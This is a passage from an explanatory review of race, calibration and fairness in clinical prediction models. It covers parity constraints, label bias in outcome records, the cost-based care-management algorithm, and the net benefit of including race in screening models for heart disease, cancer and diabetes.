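The penalties sometimes did little damage, partly because event rates were similar across groups. Readmission rates at Stanford ranged only from 4.4% to 5.8% across racial and ethnic groups, so parity did not require large changes. Hospital death rates varied more across age groups, from 0.6% to 4.0%. The study reports that penalizing models of hospital death by age had large effects on relative calibration, concentrated in a few age groups. This is consistent with the proof that parity does more damage when event rates are further apart.

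The study provides less evidence about race than its size suggests. The insurance database had no information on race, and the intensive care data had too few events to divide patients into more groups than White and "Other". The researchers also warn that penalties may exaggerate the trade-offs compared with other ways of imposing parity.

Later work mostly points in the same direction. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues followed up with models of cardiovascular risk in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022). The survey *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that they concluded that building fairness goals into training typically improves neither performance nor net benefit, and recommended adjusting thresholds after training instead. This conclusion applies when outcomes are recorded equally well in each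 group and doctors are free to choose the threshold.

Parikh and colleagues ran the most direct recent test. They trained models to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, after removing half of the positive cases in women so that the condition was less common in women than in men. An ordinary model flagged the two sexes at rates 15 percentage points apart, but its average prediction error differed between them by 1 point. When the researchers removed as much information about sex as they could from the model's internal representation of each image, the gap in flagging fell to 1 point, but the gap in average error rose to 10. For an enlarged heart, the gap in flagging fell from 13 points to 1, and the gap in average error rose from 1 to 7.

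In both tasks the AUC fell by only 0.01, so a developer who checked parity and the AUC would have concluded that enforcing parity had barely reduced the model's performance. The groups were defined by sex and the difference in disease rates was artificial, so the effects may differ in size for race, but their direction follows from the proof.

Parity achieved in training can also disappear when the patient population changes. In experiments on tabular data, Parikh and colleagues trained models for parity on data in which the groups had equal event rates, then tested them on data in which the rates differed widely. The gap between the groups' flagging rates grew from 2 percentage points to 19. A hospital therefore could not assume that a model that flags groups at equal rates elsewhere would do so among its own patients.

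Some studies report that fairness methods barely reduce model performance. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, models adjusted to improve calibration across groups, or to equalize missed cases, had an average AUC within 0.01 of the originals. This does not contradict the results above, because improving calibration is a different goal from parity, and AUC would not show any calibration lost by equalizing missed cases.

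A gap between groups can also narrow because the model got worse for one of them. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes for heart failure* reports that one model's miss rate for Black patients was 0.78 times its rate for White patients. A fairness method raised the ratio to 0.87 but made the model somewhat worse at ranking patients by risk. The ratio would rise if the model missed fewer of the White patients at risk, or if it missed more of the Black patients at risk.

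The wider literature has the same ambiguity. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022 and found that most (85%) reported reducing bias. All of them measured success with statistics that compare groups, and none tested its method in real care. Many of the methods did not aim for parity. The review shows that developers can usually shrink a chosen gap between groups, but not that doing so helps patients.

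### The case for parity

The most practical argument for parity is that it can serve as a warning sign. Developers can check it before any outcomes are known, and a large gap between groups may reveal a mistake. But the warning is unreliable because, as the first section showed, a calibrated model can violate parity and a miscalibrated one can satisfy it.

Differences in error rates can be more informative if one knows what differences an accurate model would produce. US national criteria recommend lung screening for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Coots and colleagues cite studies in which these criteria missed a larger share of lung cancers in Black people than in White people, but object that such comparisons ignore differences between the groups in the distribution of risk.

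The objection is sound if the goal is equal miss rates. But here the gap is the opposite of the one an accurate model would produce. At a 2% threshold, the risk model misses 10% of cancers in Black people and 13% in White people. The comparison is rough because the populations in these studies differ, but it suggests that the criteria leave out Black people at high risk. This fits Landy and colleagues' finding that Black smokers have a higher risk than White smokers with the same history.

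The American Heart Association's heart failure score uses race and predicts a lower risk of dying in the hospital for Black patients, so critics fear that it directs intensive care away from them. In the data behind the score, Black patients did die less often. Coots and colleagues suggest that these patients may have had unusually good access to care. If so, the score could be accurate for Black patients with similar access and too low for those at a hospital that serves poorer people. Equalizing the predictions would not show whether the score is accurate at a particular hospital. The hospital would have to compare its own patients' predicted risks with their deaths.

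Calibrating a model to biased outcome records reproduces their bias. Chouldechova raises this concern about crime data, because police never identify many offenders and may catch them at different rates in different groups. Parity corrects this bias only if the groups' true event rates are equal. Suppose that in the worked example doctors recorded only half of B's events. B's recorded rate would be 8%, A's would be 6%, and the common average would be 6.7%. Parity would then lower B's average prediction from 8% to 6.7%, although its true rate is 16%.

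The argument is stronger for scarce resources, such as donor kidneys, than for lung scans and diabetes tests, where refusing one to a Black patient does not make one available to anyone else. In 2021 the average wait for a kidney from a deceased donor was five years, and more than half of the people on the US list could expect to die or leave it before getting one. Since some patients will not get a kidney, it is reasonable to care how those losses fall across groups as well as how many lives the kidneys save.

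Sharing equally may then reduce the total benefit only slightly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 White residents with upcoming court dates, and a $10,000 budget for rides to court. Black residents lived further away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many people as possible to court produced 730 extra appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produced 710. Many people would accept 20 fewer appearances for an even split. The figures are invented, however, and the loss could be much larger elsewhere.

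A clinic without the capacity to treat everyone above the ideal threshold faces a similar choice, because it has to raise the threshold for at least some patients. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues propose plotting the total benefit of each possible set of thresholds against the benefit to the worst-off group. The clinic can then see how much total benefit it would give up to help that group more.

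Equal shares don't always help the worst-off group. In the court example, equal shares helped Black residents because serving them cost more, not because they had less need. If a clinic had 168 places for the patients in the worked example, equal shares would give group A 112 places for 72 events and group B 56 places for 96 events. A group with greater need would get more places if the clinic allocated them by predicted risk.

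Officials can also share a scarce good equally without equalizing predictions, by keeping the risk estimates accurate and setting the shares openly in the allocation rule. Coots and colleagues make this point about kidneys. The older equations for estimating kidney function used race and gave Black patients higher estimates, which made it harder for them to get a transplant. Removing race without otherwise changing the equation improves their chances, but typically makes their kidneys look less healthy than they are. Policymakers may want to give Black patients more kidneys even if some healthier patients then go ahead of sicker ones. But doctors also use the estimate to diagnose kidney disease and choose drug treatments, so underestimates that help some patients get a transplant could lead to unnecessary treatment for patients who don't need a transplant.

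## When does a difference in recorded outcomes signal biased data?

A calibration check compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, such as diagnoses, hospital admissions or deaths. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is its label, which may differ from what happened to patients. Label bias occurs when the label misses or distorts the outcome of interest more in one group than in another.

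Suppose the records show an event in 9% of group A and 6% of group B. There are three possible explanations:

- More members of A really had the event, perhaps because they live in worse conditions.
- The event was equally common in both groups, but doctors diagnosed or recorded fewer of B's cases.
- Both groups started with the same risk, but treatment prevented more events in B.

The table shows how each explanation could produce the same records for 1,000 members of each group.

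| Explanation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Events differ | 90 events, 90 recorded | 60 events, 60 recorded |
| Recording differs | 100 events, 90 recorded | 100 events, 60 recorded |
| Treatment differs | 100 events expected without treatment, 10 prevented, 90 recorded | 100 events expected without treatment, 40 prevented, 60 recorded |

In symbols:

recorded rate = u × (1 − t) × c

Here u is the group's risk without treatment, t is the share of events that treatment prevents, and c is the share of the remaining events that are recorded. Outcome records show only the product u(1 − t)c, not the separate values. If all patients have the same other inputs, a race-aware model will predict 9% for A and 6% for B under every explanation, with an E/O of 1.00 in both groups. A larger data set would make those two figures more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

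A real difference in outcomes can still result from injustice. Coots and colleagues report that researchers attribute Black men's high rates of lung cancer to social conditions. A smoker whose risk is high because of polluted air needs a scan as much as one whose risk is high for any other reason, so a model that predicts the higher risk is useful.

The racial difference in life expectancy is real, so a model can reflect it and still accurately predict the years of life gained from screening. Some critics call this label bias too, but the dispute is about how to use the prediction.

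### When records miss more cases in one group

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, everyone has the same inputs, and the true risk is 10% in both groups. The records include 90% of cases in A and 60% in B. A race-aware model predicts 9% and 6%, and a race-unaware model predicts the average, 7.5%, for everyone.

| Model | Prediction, A | Prediction, B | E/O against records, A | E/O against records, B | E/O against true events, A | E/O against true events, B |
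|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-aware | 9% | 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Race-unaware | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both models underestimate B's true risk. The race-unaware model is closer to the truth for B but further from it for A. Judged by the records, however, the race-aware model is perfect and the race-unaware model overestimates B's risk by 25%. At a decision threshold of 7%, leaving out race would give B's members the care they need, but at 8% it would take that care away from A's members without helping B's.

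This argument for leaving out race applies only if B's recorded rate is below A's, because otherwise leaving out race doesn't raise B's prediction. If B's true risk were 20% and the records still captured 60% of its cases, the race-aware model would predict B's recorded rate of 12%. The race-unaware model would predict 10.5%, which is an even larger underestimate.

Studies in earlier sections found higher recorded risks of lung cancer death, diabetes and colorectal cancer for Black people than for White people with the same inputs. If the records also miss more cases among Black people, the true gap is larger, which strengthens the case for including race. The argument for omitting race is stronger for outcomes with lower recorded rates among Black patients, such as hospital admission.

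*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) supports the worked example with an experiment on medical images. The researchers relabeled 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained models to detect disease, and tested them on correct labels. The more easily a model could tell the groups apart from the images, the more its accuracy fell for the mislabeled group. When the groups were hard to tell apart, accuracy for that group mostly recovered because the model applied what it had learned from the other group's correct labels. A model can therefore reproduce label bias without using race as an input if its other inputs reveal race.

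Unequal testing is a common source of errors in recorded outcomes. If a hospital records every untested patient as healthy, a group that gets fewer tests will seem to have less disease. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) calls this problem disparate censorship.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a race-aware model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes. They then compared its predictions with a better label that also counted cases found by a blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Including race did not prevent these underestimates, because the model had learned each group's rate of diagnosis.

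### A score that was calibrated for cost but not for illness

A label can also be recorded accurately and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

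The algorithm uses the past year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later costs and health.

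The scores were well calibrated for cost. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. Adding race to the model would probably have changed little, since costs at the same score differed by only 3% to 4%.

The scores were not calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. The severity measurements matter because a count of chronic conditions depends partly on doctors' diagnoses. If doctors had missed more conditions in Black patients than in White patients, the true gap would be larger than one condition.

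Both results can hold because Black patients had lower medical costs than equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust or discrimination.

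To estimate the effect on access to the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimates who would qualify if illness were the criterion, but not how much the additional patients would benefit.

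In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the algorithm using artificial patient records that the original researchers had generated from the real ones and made public. The data covered 48,784 patient-years, each representing one patient for one year. They converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted patients into five sets, each made up of patients with similar medical histories.

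The converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions, close to the observed average of 1.36, because its errors canceled out across sets of patients. It underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a set of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and overestimated illness in the four healthier sets.

The converted score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients (95% interval 0.47 to 0.82). Part of this gap arose because the score was too low for both groups in the high-blood-pressure set, which contained 49% of the Black patient-years and 33% of the White ones. Within that set, the underestimate was also 0.61 conditions larger for Black patients. Weighted by the 49% share, this difference accounts for about 0.3 of the 0.65.

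So correcting the score for very sick patients in general would have reduced the racial gap without closing it. The intervals understate the uncertainty in the exact figures because they cover only the artificial records and omit the uncertainty in the original sample. Modenesi and colleagues also stress that their audit found the problem only because they could check the score against a better outcome than cost.

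Older heart disease models used too narrow a label. The Framingham score predicted coronary heart disease, but people also used it to estimate overall cardiovascular risk. Coots and colleagues describe this use as a possible source of label bias because the score did not count heart failure, which Black Americans have at higher rates. The Pooled Cohort Equations also left out heart failure.

### When the label is a doctor's decision

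In the Boston emergency department study, Licoppe and colleagues used the decision to admit a patient as the label. Adding race made the model miss more of the Black patients whom doctors admitted.

The researchers tested the models on 25,073 visits by Black patients, of which 7,113 ended in admission. The published rates imply that the model with race correctly predicted about 735 fewer of these admissions than the model without it. It also wrongly predicted admission for about 774 fewer of the visits that ended with the patient going home. These differences nearly cancel, so accuracy barely changed.

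If the admission decisions were right, the versions with and without race made about the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds. But if doctors were sending home Black patients who needed a bed, some of the 774 "corrected" predictions were right before the correction. The calibration curves were generally good in every group with and without race, but they cannot show whether the decisions were right because they compare predictions with those same decisions.

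An admission can reflect how ill the patient is, how the doctor judges the case, and what the patient wants. Licoppe and colleagues note that patients can insist on admission or refuse it, and that the data do not show who made the choice. Income, insurance and the ability to take time off work may also affect the decision. The model used only what staff recorded on arrival, such as vital signs and the main complaint, so Black patients' lower admission rate could also reflect differences in illness that those inputs miss.

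Whether doctors' past decisions are a suitable label depends on what the model is for. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need tonight wants to predict what its doctors will actually decide, including any bias in those decisions. But if it wants to identify which patients need a bed, it should check past decisions for bias before using them as the standard.

One check is to follow the patients whom doctors sent home. If the Black patients in this group died or returned seriously ill more often than White patients with the same predicted chance of admission, that would suggest doctors had admitted too few Black patients. Deaths would be the better measure, because returning to the hospital also depends on access to care. The Boston study examined only admissions. Its researchers recommend against using race in such models without first evaluating the effect of including it, and suggest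 that race may be more suitable for auditing.

### When the inputs are unreliable

Errors in a model's inputs have different implications from errors in its label. If the outcome is reliable but an input is less informative for one group, a race-aware model can learn this and correct for it.

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. The model predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years, partly from whether participants reported a family history of the disease. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report one (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely to answer "don't know" (7.2% compared with 4.4%), yet a slightly higher proportion of them developed the cancer.

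Reported family history predicted cancer in White participants, with an odds ratio of 1.74 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38), but not in Black participants, with an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29). The race-unaware model had to use one odds ratio for everyone, 1.26. It underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants.

The race-aware model allowed the effect of family history to differ by race and was better calibrated for both groups. It also raised the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. (The paper's text misstates the odds ratios as percentages. It describes an odds ratio of 1.26 as "1.26% higher odds", when the correct figure is 26%.)

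The researchers attribute the difference in predictive value mainly to less reliable reporting by Black participants. Less reliable reporting can explain only a small part of the race-unaware model's underestimate of Black participants' risk. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants. If the true share with a family history were 8.4% in both groups, about 2.7% of the Black participants who reported none would actually have had one. If family history raised the odds for that 2.7% by 80%, as the race-aware model estimated for White participants, the average odds among all Black participants who reported none would rise by only about 2%. The researchers say the higher odds probably also reflect differences in screening, access to care and environment.

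Missing family histories are also unlikely to be the only reason that reported ones failed to predict cancer. They make the comparison group slightly riskier but do not lower the risk of people who correctly report a history. For missing histories alone to reduce the odds ratio from 1.80 to 1.02, the race-aware model's estimate for Black participants, nearly everyone who reported no family history would need to have had one. Even at the end of the confidence interval for the racial difference that most favors this explanation, about one in five of them would. Some participants may have reported a history they did not have, or an unmeasured factor may have weakened the association.

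The practical result doesn't depend on the explanation. The researchers counted cancers from state registries, death records and follow-up surveys, and their findings held under other definitions of the outcome. If these sources missed more cancers in Black participants, the race-unaware model's underestimate would be larger than it appeared.

### Selection into the hospital

Records can also be accurate but cover only some of the people a model will be used for, as in heart failure. The American Heart Association's score, which gives Black patients a lower risk of dying in the hospital, also uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, two blood tests and a history of chronic lung disease, according to *"Get with the Guidelines Heart Failure Risk Score" for mortality prediction*.

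National data show the same pattern. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Outcomes and Treatment of Patients*, a study of US hospital admissions for heart failure, found that 3.09% of White patients, 2.23% of Hispanic patients and 1.83% of Black patients died in the hospital. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had 26% lower odds of death than White patients (odds ratio 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.81).

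A hospital is unlikely to miss a death on its own wards, so under-recording probably doesn't explain the difference. But the figures cover only admitted patients. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people with heart failure, of whom 100 are severely ill with a 10% risk of death and 900 are mildly ill with a 1% risk. Hospitals admit all the severe cases in both groups, and 100 of the mild cases in A and 400 in B, perhaps because people in B have no regular doctor to treat them outside the hospital.

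In A, 11 of the 200 inpatients (5.5%) die, compared with 14 of 500 (2.8%) in B. The disease is the same in both groups, but admission implies less severe illness in B. Unless the model's other inputs fully capture severity, a race-aware model trained on inpatients will assign B a lower risk. That is correct for patients admitted in the same way, but it would be wrong if a doctor used the score to decide whom to admit.

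Coots and colleagues propose a different process, in which the Black patients whose data were used to build the score had unusually good access to care. They cite research in which a previous outpatient visit with one of the hospital's cardiologists was among the strongest predictors of admission to its cardiology service, and fewer Black patients had had such a visit. Researchers could test for either process by following everyone who arrives with heart failure, including those sent home, and counting deaths wherever they occur.

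### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct way to check for biased data is to use an outcome that does not depend on access to care. The US health survey behind the diabetes studies tested participants' blood, so it could identify people with undiagnosed diabetes. Unequal diagnosis is therefore unlikely to explain why the race-unaware model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people.

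Deaths are also hard to miss, although recorded causes of death can be wrong and treatment affects who dies. Landy and colleagues found a higher risk of lung cancer death among African Americans. Worse treatment could contribute to that difference, but gaps in the records from undiagnosed cancers in living patients could not create it.

If no single outcome is clearly best, researchers can compare several. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, without race. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of predicted risk.

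| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models performed fairly similarly on the standard measures, but the Black share of selected patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. The racial pattern therefore depends heavily on the label, but which label is right depends on what the program is meant to achieve. Agreement between labels is reassuring only if they depend on access to care in different ways, because two labels that both require a doctor's visit could share the same bias.

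The stage of a disease at diagnosis is another clue. If doctors find most of A's cases early and most of B's cases late, B probably has more undiagnosed early disease. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to estimate how many cases are missing. Its model treats each patient's true stage (no disease, early or late) as unknown. From test dates, test results and stage at diagnosis, it estimates how quickly the disease develops and how often doctors test each kind of patient. It then predicts who would have been diagnosed if everyone had been tested as often as a chosen reference group.

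The researchers first tried the method on simulated patients, whose true disease status they knew. In the group that doctors tested less often, an ordinary model that used group membership had an E/O of about 0.75. (The paper reports the inverse ratio.) Leaving out group membership raised it only to 0.77, because another input partly revealed the group and the two groups differed in true risk. With the correction, the E/O was 0.99. The correction worked less well when tests sometimes missed the disease (0.83) or when the disease progressed faster in the less-tested group (1.11). Faster progression leads to late diagnoses, as less testing does, so the method cannot always distinguish the two.

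The researchers then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 members of UK Biobank. They estimated that doctors had diagnosed only 58% of the people with the disease by the end of five years. Diabetes had by far the largest effect on testing, multiplying the odds of a test in any six months by about ten. For people without diabetes, the E/O was 0.65 for the ordinary model and 0.99 for the corrected one. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because some of the "observed" cases were estimates from the method itself.

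Patients who were not White had 49% higher odds of being tested than White patients with the same recorded characteristics. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest that other illnesses missing from their model may explain this. Still, this finding is a reason not to assume that records always miss more disease in minority groups. Where doctors test a minority group more, the records can exaggerate its risk relative to White patients.

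Differences in treatment require another method. Neher and Wolfson define a model as calibrated if the average of Y⁰ − ŝ is zero in each group, where Y⁰ is the outcome a patient would have had without treatment and ŝ is the predicted risk. In the example at the start of this section, suppose 800 of B's 1,000 members took a drug that halved their risk from 10% to 5%. They would have 40 events, and the 200 untreated members would have 20. The overall rate is 6%, but the rate among untreated members is 10%, so a prediction of 6% is too low for deciding who needs the drug.

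Doctors tend to treat patients at higher risk, so untreated patients are not a fair sample. The researchers combine two models. One predicts outcomes from the characteristics of untreated patients, and the other estimates each patient's chance of treatment. Untreated patients who resemble treated ones then count for more. If doctors treat 80% of similar patients, each untreated patient in that group counts as five.

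With enough data, the combined estimate is accurate if either model is correct. But it can be wrong if doctors choose treatments for reasons missing from the records, such as a patient's frailty. It also needs enough untreated patients in each group, which may be hard to find when nearly everyone at high risk receives the drug.

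## How much does the miscalibration matter for patients?

A wrong risk estimate usually harms a patient only if it changes a decision. If a smoker's real risk of lung cancer is 6% and a model estimates it at 4%, the doctor recommends a scan either way, because both figures are above the 2% threshold. The total harm from miscalibration therefore depends on how many decisions it changes and how much each change harms the patient.

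### What a wrong decision costs

Coots and colleagues measure this with a simple model in their 2025 study of three diseases. Intervening on someone who has the disease, or would otherwise develop it, brings a benefit of 1. Every intervention also costs c, whether or not the person needed it. The cost includes money, side effects and time off work. Doing nothing is worth 0. For a person whose true risk is r, the expected value of intervening is:

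r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (−c) = r − c

Intervening is worthwhile if a patient's risk, r, is greater than c, the downside of intervening as a fraction of the benefit to someone who would otherwise have the event. The best decision threshold, t, therefore equals c. For example, a guideline that recommends statins at a 7.5% risk implies that the downside of treating one person is 7.5% of the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke.

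Averaging this value over N patients gives (TP × (1 − t) − FP × t) / N. This is the net benefit formula given earlier, multiplied by 1 − t, so the better of two models at a given threshold is the same by both measures.

The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between the person's risk and the treatment threshold. If a model wrongly leaves 200 people with an 8% risk untreated when the threshold is 7.5%, the total loss is 200 × 0.005 = 1 unit, where a unit is the benefit of treating a single case. Treating all 200 would have brought 16 units of benefit, since 16 of them will have the event, but the downsides of treatment would have offset 200 × 0.075 = 15 units, leaving a net gain of 1.

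The loss grows faster than the error. Suppose a group of 10,000 has 200 people in each percentage point of risk above the threshold. A model that underestimates everyone's risk by 1 point misses 200 people, who lose an average of 0.005 units each, or 1 unit in total. A model that underestimates by 4 points misses 800 people, who lose an average of 0.02 units each, or 16 units in total.

Manski uses similar reasoning to argue that leaving out race harms patients of all races. If risk estimates are accurate and one patient's care does not affect another's, an extra predictor cannot make the best available decisions worse, because doctors could always ignore it. But omitting race does harm only if it changes some decisions, and the proof doesn't quantify that harm.

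### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

Coots and colleagues estimated the size of the harm for three race-aware models. They lacked the data to refit the models without race, so they removed it by marginalization, which means averaging over race. They did this for each person in three steps:

1. Calculate the person's risk as if they were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in turn, keeping all other inputs the same.
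2. Estimate the probability that someone with those other inputs belongs to each group.
3. Average the risks, using the probabilities as weights.

This is the same weighted average as in the earlier example with groups A and B, but with four groups.

Suppose a smoker's five-year risk of lung cancer would be 1.8% if White, 2.6% if Black, 1.0% if Hispanic and 1.1% if Asian, and that the probabilities of belonging to these groups are 75%, 12%, 8% and 5%. The weighted average risk is 1.8%. This is right for a White smoker, but it puts a Black smoker below the 2% screening threshold, which results in a loss of 0.026 − 0.020 = 0.006 units.

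The researchers used national survey data for cardiovascular disease and breast cancer, and data from a large screening trial for lung cancer. The table gives net benefit per 10,000 people, compared with never intervening.

| Disease | Intervention and threshold | Net benefit without race | Extra net benefit with race | Same decision with and without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | Statin, 7.5% | 388 | 2.0 | 98% |
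| Breast cancer | Preventive drug, 1.67% | 11 | 0.49 | 97% |
| Lung cancer | CT scan, 2% | 158 | 1.76 | 95% |

Including race in the risk models raised net benefit by about 0.5% for cardiovascular disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. For cardiovascular disease, about 200 people in 10,000 received a different decision, and they gained 2.0 units of net benefit in total, or 0.01 each. Their risks were therefore about 1 percentage point from the decision threshold on average. For lung cancer, the average distance was about a third of a percentage point.

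Black people benefited most from the race-aware model of cardiovascular disease, Asian people from the breast cancer model and Hispanic people from the lung cancer model. The largest gain in any group was 17 units per 10,000 people.

### Diabetes

In the diabetes study, Coots and colleagues fitted models with and without race directly to survey data, so their results do not depend on marginalization. The race-unaware model's largest errors were for Asian patients, and adding ten more variables did not remove the miscalibration.

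The researchers assumed that a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, and that finding a case of diabetes is worth 70 times as much, or $7,000. Screening is then worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%, which is close to the recommended threshold of 1.5%.

We can use these figures to calculate the cost of the errors for the two hypothetical patients in the first section. The Asian patient, whose actual risk is about 2%, misses a test with a net benefit of 0.02 × $7,000 − $100 = $40. The White patient, whose actual risk is 1.3%, gets a test that costs $9 more than its expected benefit.

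The table shows the average gain from adding race to the model. The last column divides that gain by $7,000 to convert it to the units of the three-disease study.

| Group | Same decision with and without race | Gain per person | Gain per 10,000 people, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 | 11 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | 2.3 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | 0.07 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | 0.06 |

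The overall gain from using the race-aware model was about $1.50 per person, or 2.1 units per 10,000, similar to the result for cardiovascular disease. Black and Hispanic patients gained almost nothing, even though the race-unaware model underestimated their risk. The race-aware model put about nine in ten of them above the screening threshold, and most would also have been offered a test under the race-unaware model.

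Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give figures from the same survey that sound more serious. If the model omitted race, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have a test with a net cost. These figures are compatible with the small dollar amounts because they count wrong decisions without measuring how much each one matters.

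### When there are too few places

Errors in predicted risk can do much more harm when a clinic cannot treat everyone who would benefit. Suppose a model gives 800 people a risk of 15%, but the true risk is 10% for half of them and 20% for the other half. If the treatment threshold is 7.5% and the clinic can treat everyone above it, all 800 should get treatment, so the errors don't affect who is treated.

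Now suppose there are only 400 places. The model cannot distinguish between the 800 people, so the clinic chooses at random and reaches 400 × 0.15 = 60 people who would have the event. Choosing by real risk would reach 400 × 0.20 = 80. The clinic treats 400 people either way, so the cost of treatment is the same and the model's errors lose 20 units.

With a shortage, the number of places determines the cutoff, which can be far above the risk at which the benefits of treatment equal its drawbacks. People near the cutoff then have a lot to gain from treatment, so who gets it matters much more than it would without a shortage.

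Coots and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Including race would then increase the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 units per 10,000 people, from 533 without it. In the diabetes study, limiting tests to the riskiest half of Americans made the gain from including race about ten times as large for racial minorities. But for breast cancer, the gains stayed small at every cutoff.

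These shortages are hypothetical, and the researchers note that the three models in the later study are meant for individual decisions, not rationing. But rationing is common elsewhere in medicine. During the covid-19 pandemic, many US states developed race-aware rules for allocating scarce treatments.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, explain why the two situations also raise different questions of fairness. When a doctor and patient weigh the benefits and harms of a treatment, both want an accurate estimate, and Paulus and Kent call such predictions "non-polar". Predictions are "polar" when patients compete for donor organs or intensive care, because each patient wants a high score. They can also be polar in the other direction, as when officials use them to decide whom to investigate for child abuse and the people being scored want a low score.

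In the example with 400 places, random selection gives 200 places to people with a 10% risk, and selection by real risk gives them none. The lower-risk group therefore loses treatment for 20 people who will have the event, while the higher-risk group gains treatment for 40. More accurate predictions increase the total benefit but leave one group worse off. Manski's conclusion that omitting race harms every group therefore does not hold when treatment is rationed.

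The conflict is not always large. When Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues limited lung scans to 3% of people in UK Biobank, they compared ways of setting separate thresholds for the most deprived fifth and everyone else. Among the most efficient options, the choice changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2 per 10,000 people, but the total benefit by only 0.8. (Their unit is the difference between a person with untreated lung cancer and one without the disease.)

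### Calculators in use

A guideline can change the consequences of a model's errors even if the model stays the same. *Investigating Real-world Consequences of Biases in Commonly Used Clinical Calculators* (2023) used records from Stanford's hospitals to examine three calculators that omit race.

CHA2DS2-VASc estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Under a 2014 US guideline, doctors recommended blood thinners to patients with a score of 2 or more. The calculator ranked patients by risk more accurately among Hispanic patients than in any other racial group, with a c statistic of 0.73. Yet among patients below the threshold, Hispanic patients had the highest rate of stroke, at 3.30% (95% confidence interval 2.13% to 4.65%), because those with a score of 1 had an unexpectedly high risk.

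A newer guideline raised the threshold for women from 2 to 3. Hispanic patients then had the lowest stroke rate below the threshold, 1.78%, and the researchers say the disparity vanished. But the rate fell only because the group below the threshold now included women with a score of 2, who had fewer strokes. The new guideline doesn't recommend blood thinners for any more Hispanic patients, because everyone below the old threshold is also below the new one. Comparing stroke rates at each score near the threshold would be more informative.

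The errors sometimes fell on White patients rather than minority groups. The sPESI calculator helps doctors decide which patients with a blood clot in the lungs can go home early. It ranked patients by risk equally well in the White and Hispanic groups, but White patients with the lowest score were more likely to die than Hispanic patients with the same score. Of those White patients, 12.8% died within 30 days (95% confidence interval 7.5% to 18.1%).

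The third calculator, MELD, helps prioritize patients for liver transplants. Among patients whose scores gave them low priority, White patients again had the highest death rate, 2.4%. These results come from a single health system, and some groups were too small to assess. The researchers also used the scores, rather than doctors' decisions, to infer who would go without treatment.

### What the small estimates assume

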